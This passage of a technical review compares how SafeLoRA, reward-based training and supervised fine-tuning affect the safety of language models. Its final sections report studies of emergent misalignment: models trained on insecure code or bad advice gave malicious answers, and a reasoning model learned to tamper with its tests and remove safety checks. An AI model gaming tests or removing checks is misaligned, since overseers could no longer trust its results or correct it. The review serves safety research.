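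The similarity is $0.6/(\sqrt{10}\times 0.6)$, or about 0.32, so SafeLoRA replaces the update. The 3 disappears because chat training never changed the layer in that direction. The 1 shrinks to 0.6, whereas an exact projection would leave it unchanged. Hsu and colleagues also tried the exact projection, but it took about 250 times as long to compute and did slightly worse in their tests.

The shrinking may be an important part of how the method works. In one test, the team trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples and then projected every layer. The resulting model scored 6.34 for following instructions and 1.055 for harmfulness (on a scale where 1 is safest), almost the same as the original model's 6.31 and 1.058. We would expect this if the projection had simply cancelled most of the training.

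A developer wants to cancel harmful training without losing useful training. In a more realistic test, the team mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of summarising conversations. Projecting only the seven least similar layers cut the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse from 45% to 9%, while the summary score fell from 50.7 to 49.8. Projecting more layers tended to make the summaries worse.

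The method also assumes that $V$ represents safety. Chat training teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation as well as to refuse, so $V$ contains all of these changes. An update's similarity to $V$ therefore doesn't establish whether the update is safe or harmful.

### Choosing by trade-off, limit or floor

Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied SafeLoRA to their own fine-tuned models. From the available settings and epochs, they picked the SafeLoRA checkpoint with the lowest harmfulness and the one with the highest accuracy. They compared both with the most accurate ordinary LoRA checkpoint. The results for Llama-8B on GSM8K were:

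| Option | Accuracy (%) | Harmfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before fine-tuning | 45.9 | 5.1 |
| LoRA | 68.5 | 6.9 |
| SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint | 49.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 67.8 | 3.2 |

Both SafeLoRA checkpoints are more accurate and less harmful than the base model, so the base model is no longer a candidate. LoRA remains one because none of the others is more accurate, even though it is the most harmful of the four.

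Among the three remaining options, higher accuracy comes with more harmful answers. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint scores 18 points higher on accuracy than the safest one and gives about 13 more harmful answers out of 1,840 (0.7 points). Compared with that checkpoint, LoRA solves only nine more maths problems out of 1,319 (0.7 points) but gives about 69 more harmful answers.

Most developers would probably choose the middle option, but a firm requirement can change that. They can set a limit on harmfulness and take the most accurate option within it, or set a minimum accuracy and take the least harmful option above it:

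| Requirement | Choice |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness of at most 3% | SafeLoRA, safest |
| Harmfulness of at most 5% | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
| Harmfulness of at most 7% | LoRA |
| Accuracy of at least 65% | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
| Accuracy of at least 68% | LoRA |

A third approach is to subtract a penalty from the accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} - \lambda \times \text{harmfulness}$$

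Here $\lambda$ is the number of accuracy points a developer would give up to avoid one point of harmfulness. The middle option is best for any $\lambda$ between about 0.2 and 26, so the developer doesn't need a precise value. Averaging ranks would tie the two SafeLoRA checkpoints, even though their accuracy differs by 18 points.

d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, automate a related search. They look for settings and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that make answers both less harmful and more relevant. On a small Qwen model, the most effective setting was one that encouraged repetition, so better scores may not mean better answers.

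### How far the SafeLoRA result extends

The middle option doesn't always look this good. There are 16 combinations of four models and four tasks with checkable answers. Comparing the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint with the most accurate LoRA checkpoint in each gives a very even split:

| Most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint, compared with LoRA | Combinations |
|---|---|
| At least as accurate and less harmful | 5 |
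| Less accurate and less harmful | 6 |
| Less accurate and more harmful | 5 |

For Qwen-8B on GSM8K, SafeLoRA raised accuracy from 76.8% to 81.6% and lowered harmfulness from 7.0% to 5.9%. For the same model on Science10k, it lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 75.9% and raised harmfulness from 5.7% to 9.7%. A developer would have to test SafeLoRA on their own model and task before relying on it.

The comparison also slightly favours SafeLoRA, because the team picked a SafeLoRA checkpoint for its low harmfulness but didn't do the same for LoRA. With 20 combinations of setting and epoch, the safest LoRA checkpoint would presumably have scored below 6.9%. The lowest of many noisy scores also tends to be lower than that checkpoint's true rate, so it would be more reliable to select a checkpoint with one set of questions and report its harmfulness on another.

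Another problem is that the base model's accuracy of 45.9% looks too low. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 84.5% for the same model on GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) measured 73.8% in *SafeMERGE*. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say that differences in answer format may have led them to underestimate accuracy, and some of their other base scores also look too low. For instance, Llama-1B scored 19.3% on ARC, where guessing among four options would give 25%.

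If the base model's real accuracy on GSM8K is about 74%, fine-tuning may not have improved both accuracy and safety, and much of the gain in accuracy may come from learning to present answers in the expected form. This probably affects the comparison between LoRA and SafeLoRA less, since both had learned that form.

Djuhera and colleagues tested the same model and task, and their results support the general pattern:

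| Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Accuracy (%) | Harmfulness, DirectHarm (%) | Harmfulness, HexPhi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73.8 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| LoRA | 78.2 | 28.3 | 14.7 |
| SafeLoRA | 77.9 | 15.1 | 7.1 |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5 | 8.8 | 6.3 |

DirectHarm and HexPhi are two sets of harmful requests. SafeLoRA again lost very little accuracy and removed much of the harm, but this time it beat the base model on both accuracy and safety only when harm was measured on HexPhi, not on DirectHarm. SafeMERGE, the team's own method, did best in every column. It blends the least similar layers with those of a model trained to refuse harmful requests, so unlike SafeLoRA it needs safety data.

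### How much a score changes between runs

Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can change how harmful a fine-tuned model is. They trained each model with five seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama-1B after four epochs on Dolly, one run complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. Scores also varied when they gave the same fine-tuned model the same questions again, and this variation was larger than for the base model.

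Sampling temperature had a less consistent effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased average harmfulness for the Llama models but made no clear difference for the Mistral ones. Even for Llama, the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a single run at each temperature could have shown the opposite.

The content of the training data mattered more. Harmfulness rose far less when Llama-1B was trained on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions than when it was trained on the original answers. Fine-tuning therefore seems to increase harmfulness mostly through new content or a new style of answer, rather than through the LoRA process itself. It is unclear which models Fraser and colleagues used, because they describe them as instruction-tuned but link to the plain pretrained versions, which would have had less safety training to lose.

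A model's safety verdicts can vary between attempts at the same request, even without further fine-tuning. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four chat models 876 harmful requests at four temperatures with five seeds each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different verdicts across the 20 attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

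The overall harmfulness rate should vary less than these individual verdicts, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. But the gap between the two SafeLoRA checkpoints for Llama-8B on GSM8K, 2.5% against 3.2%, could be due to chance even if training runs didn't vary at all. The gap between 3.2% and 6.9% is too large to be explained by the sample of 1,840 questions alone. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report the spread across LoRA settings, not across repeated runs of one setting, so we don't know whether a new seed would shrink this second gap.

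### Larger models, other languages and shifted data

The largest model in the main study has eight billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much bigger ones. Commercial fine-tuning services may also give different results. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model became less harmful on average, but according to the logs, OpenAI had also run its own safety checks. Outsiders can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of any other safeguards in such a service.

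All of the training data and safety questions were in English. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the language of harmless training data can change the result considerably. Gemma-3-1B complied with harmful requests far more often after fine-tuning in every language tested except Irish, and its compliance rate often doubled. A checkpoint that stays within a harmfulness limit in English could therefore exceed it in another language.

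The accuracy scores have a similar gap, because every task's test questions came from the same dataset as its training questions. Djuhera and colleagues also tested general knowledge and instruction-following, and those scores changed by less than half a point when Llama-8B was fine-tuned on GSM8K. But those are different tasks, so the scores don't measure OOD accuracy. SafeLoRA's small loss of accuracy on GSM8K could be larger on maths problems written by other people, or it could disappear if the projection removes patterns that only help on GSM8K. Testing the saved checkpoints on a second set of maths problems would settle this without more training.

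## Training on examples compared with training on rewards

Every fine-tuned model in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study learned by imitating example answers. A developer can instead let the model write its own answers and reward the good ones. Several studies from 2025 found that this does less damage to what a model already knows than imitation does, and one reported that it also preserves safety. But if the reward favours the wrong behaviour, the model can start to misbehave in situations unrelated to the training task.

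### The two training signals

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a question $x^*$ with an example answer $y^*$ and makes each token of that answer more likely, given the tokens before it:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log p(y^*_t \mid x^*, y^*_{<t})\Big]$$

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks where a program can check the answer, such as maths problems with known solutions. The model writes its own answer $Y$, and the reward $f(x, Y)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training maximises

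$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{RLVR}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x, Y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they drift apart. The constant $\beta$ sets how much the model loses by drifting.

The most common algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times. If one answer out of four is correct, training makes that answer more likely and the other three less likely. This kind of training can only reinforce answers that the model already gives at least occasionally, whereas SFT can push a model towards answers it would almost never have written.

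### A bound on the change in safety

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tried to prove that RLVR can leave safety intact. They assume that the model answers each prompt by first choosing one of a limited number of "paths" (roughly, approaches to answering). Path $r$ gives a correct answer with probability $g(r)$ and a safe answer with probability $s(r)$. Training changes how often the model takes each path, but not $g$ or $s$.

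Under this assumption, the best possible model takes path $r$ with probability

$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r)\,w(r)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}, \qquad w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

so it favours the more successful paths. The resulting change in the share of safe answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

The second assumption is that success and safety are independent across paths, so their covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward, such as one that is always zero outside the target task, would make them independent.

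Here is an invented example with two paths and $\beta = 0.4$:

| | Path A | Path B | Safe answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.80 | 0.40 | |
| Chance of a safe answer | 0.90 | 0.70 | |
| How often the starting model takes it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| How often the trained model takes it | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Safety improves because the more successful path is also the safer one. If the two paths' safety values were swapped, the share of safe answers would fall to 0.75.

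When success and safety aren't independent, Cho and colleagues offer a worst-case limit:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]\big| \le \sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{p^*(r)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

In the example, this limit is 0.46, about ten times the actual change. The limit is even less useful with the values of $\beta$ that the team used in its experiments, 0.0001 and 0.001. The best model would then take path A practically every time, and the limit would be 1, which allows any change. With $\beta$ this small, the limit rules out some changes only if the starting model already took the most successful path more than half of the time.

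A more basic problem is that the objective covers only the training prompts, which in these experiments are mostly maths problems. Neither the reward nor the penalty applies to a request for help with a crime, because the model never receives one during training. The proof finds the best behaviour for each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning maths could change how it responds to such requests. The theory can't rule this out, so only experiments can show whether it happens.

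### Six models trained on rewards and two on examples

The experiments covered six RLVR models and two SFT models, all built on versions of Qwen2.5. Cho and colleagues trained three of the RLVR models and downloaded the rest. Each model answered 1,418 unsafe prompts from five sets, and the HarmBench classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. A second judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 4.

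The table pools the HarmBench results for the five sets and puts them next to accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems:

| Starting model and training | MATH500 before (%) | MATH500 after (%) | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RLVR on maths | 64.6 | 78.2 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Math-7B, RLVR on maths | 63.6 | 80.2 | 59.8 | 51.0 |
| Math-7B, RLVR on maths with another algorithm | 63.6 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 39.4 |
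| 7B-Instruct, RLVR on maths | 77.2 | 76.2 | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| 7B-Instruct, RLVR on code | 77.2 | not reported | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| 32B-Instruct, RLVR on maths | 81.6 | 82.2 | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| 32B-Instruct, SFT (OpenThinker) | 81.6 | 93.2 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 32B-Instruct, SFT (s1.1) | 81.6 | 91.6 | 9.8 | 44.1 |

(The accuracy change in the third row is uncertain, because the paper lists that model under different starting models in different places.)

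On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains safety. But the average fall comes entirely from the two models that started from Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 60% of the prompts before any training. The other four RLVR models became slightly more harmful.

The largest of these rises, four points, was in the 32B model, which was the safest before adaptation. It gave about 57 more harmful answers than before, which is more than the choice of prompts would easily explain. The study adapted only this model with both SFT and RLVR, so it provides the fairest comparison, which suggests that RLVR reduced safety somewhat, but much less than SFT did.

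Even this comparison isn't matched on task accuracy. RLVR raised the 32B model's MATH500 score by 0.6 points, while the two SFT models gained 10 and almost 12 points. On the harder AIME24 benchmark, the RLVR model went from 13.3% to 16.7%, and the SFT models reached 53.3% and 60.0%. The RLVR model may have stayed safer partly because it learned much less.

The models weren't matched on distance from the starting model either, and the paper doesn't report that distance. The KL penalty is unlikely to have kept the RLVR model close, because with $\beta = 0.001$, a KL divergence of 10 lowers the training objective by only 0.01, as much as getting one more question in a hundred wrong. The training data differed too, so the study compares the training setups as a whole and can't isolate the effect of rewards.

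The first two rows of the table are better evidence for RLVR. Both models gained at least 13 points on MATH500, while the harmful share rose by less than three points in one and fell by almost nine in the other. However, neither model was instruction-tuned beforehand, so there were fewer refusals for training to remove. A stronger test would train the same safety-tuned model on the same questions, once with examples and once with rewards, then compare checkpoints with equal accuracy and report the KL divergence of each.

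### Why training on a model's own answers forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two kinds of training at equal accuracy on the new task. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. They used no KL penalty.

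The language model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as it improved on the new task with reinforcement learning, but they fell substantially with SFT, most of all for maths. None of the six measures refusals, although one, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

The team found that forgetting depends mainly on how far the model's answers to the new task have moved from those of the starting model. They measured this as $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}[\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\Vert\,\pi)]$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\tau$ is the new task. This measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy task with a small network, whichever training method they used, and 71% in the language models. Changes in the toy network's weights or internal activations explained at most 58%.

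In the toy task, a network looks at a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. Suppose the starting network sees a 4 and answers "4" half of the time, "8" 10% of the time and some odd digit otherwise. It could become perfectly accurate in several ways:

| New behaviour | KL divergence from the starting network |
|---|---|
| "4" 83% of the time and "8" 17% | 0.51 |
| Always "4" | 0.69 |
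| Always "8" | 2.30 |

The first option keeps the original ratio of 4s to 8s and only removes the wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning ends up at the correct solution closest to the starting model. SFT ends up wherever its labels lead, which could be "always 8". (The table and the proof use the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, but in the toy task that version predicted forgetting almost as well.)

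If closeness to the starting model is what matters, SFT should do just as well when its examples are close to that model. The team tested this by training the toy network on the labels with the smallest possible KL divergence from the starting model, and the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. The source of the answers therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

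Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT. They trained Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic, and included two safety datasets among the tests of forgetting. But their main comparison averages the safety results with those from the other tests, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is in safety.

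Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Cho and colleagues' proof relies on that penalty, so it probably doesn't describe the main reason training on rewards preserves behaviour.

Training on the starting model's own correct answers wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, because those answers become out of date as the model changes. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each epoch, the model forgot much less during SFT. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs. These results fit Fraser and colleagues' finding that Llama-1B became less harmful when trained on its own answers than when trained on the original ones, although that study didn't refresh the answers.

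### Narrow training that changes behaviour everywhere

Staying close to the starting model helps only if training rewards the right behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and that it didn't appear when the training code was secure or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational.

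In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in each field, then asked it 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. All the bad-advice datasets caused substantial misalignment. For example, when someone needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

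Mild misalignment appeared even when only some of the examples were bad, at 25% wrong health advice or 75% insecure code. The size of the effect varies greatly between set-ups. Wang and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues, who found that a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while still writing coherently 99% of the time. Training GPT-4o on ordinary wrong answers written by people caused less than 1% misalignment once Wang and colleagues excluded checkpoints that had become incoherent. Most of the strong results come from bad answers that another model wrote on purpose.

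To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into many features. One feature was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many such characters in pretraining, and that strengthening a malicious one makes the bad training answers more likely but also brings out the character's other behaviour.

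### Misalignment after reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Many of the resulting models became broadly misaligned too. The only training signal was a score, so this happened without the models copying anyone else's bad answers.

The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, although safety training made no clear difference in the SFT experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more when a model learns from its own answers. This fits the explanation in *RL's Razor*, because reinforcement learning builds on what the model already tends to do, whether good or bad.

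A developer would rarely reward bad advice on purpose, but could easily do so by accident. In another experiment, a model from the o3-mini family learned to write programs that pass a set of tests. The grader didn't detect when the model tampered with the tests, and by the end of training the model was cheating about 80% of the time. A copy trained with a stricter grader almost never cheated.

Both models scored 0% on the 44 misalignment questions, but the cheating model was more likely to confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal. Cho and colleagues conclude that the most important factor in keeping a model safe is whether the reward is verifiable. Programming tests are a verifiable reward, but here the model learned to cheat because it could change the tests.

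Anthropic reported a more severe version in November 2025. Its models learned to cheat in the company's coding environments and then misbehaved on unrelated tests. The effect looks less consistent in models with public weights. Olmo and GPT-OSS models also learned to cheat in similar environments, but became more misaligned only in some runs and mainly on one or two tests.

### Which tests can find the problem

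*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a replication study, shows how easily the choice of test or training data can mislead. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At regular points, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. The model became misaligned in the first stage, recovered after about 40 safe examples and then seemed immune to further risky advice.

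The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. This result is a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' repair, in which 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, almost eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o. Some of the other misbehaviour they tested for hadn't fully returned to its original level after 180 steps.

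Rao and colleagues also tried StrongReject, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. Emergent misalignment mostly affects answers to harmless questions, so a model could pass the refusal tests that most fine-tuning studies use and still give dangerous advice to someone asking for ordinary help.

Tests on the training task can't reveal the problem either. A model that learned to write insecure code will write more of it on held-out programming requests, and a model that learned to cheat will keep getting high scores from the same grader. The harm appears when the bad behaviour carries over to other situations, often to questions that the developer never thought of as part of the task. OOD accuracy doesn't measure this emergent misalignment, because it only measures whether correct behaviour carries over to new data.

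An evaluation therefore has to include harmless questions on unrelated subjects, and separate tests for deception and for interference with safety checks. Internal measurements may help when evaluators don't know which questions to ask. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the feature linked to malicious characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the score on the 44 questions was still zero. But the team found that feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, so it may not detect new kinds of misbehaviour.
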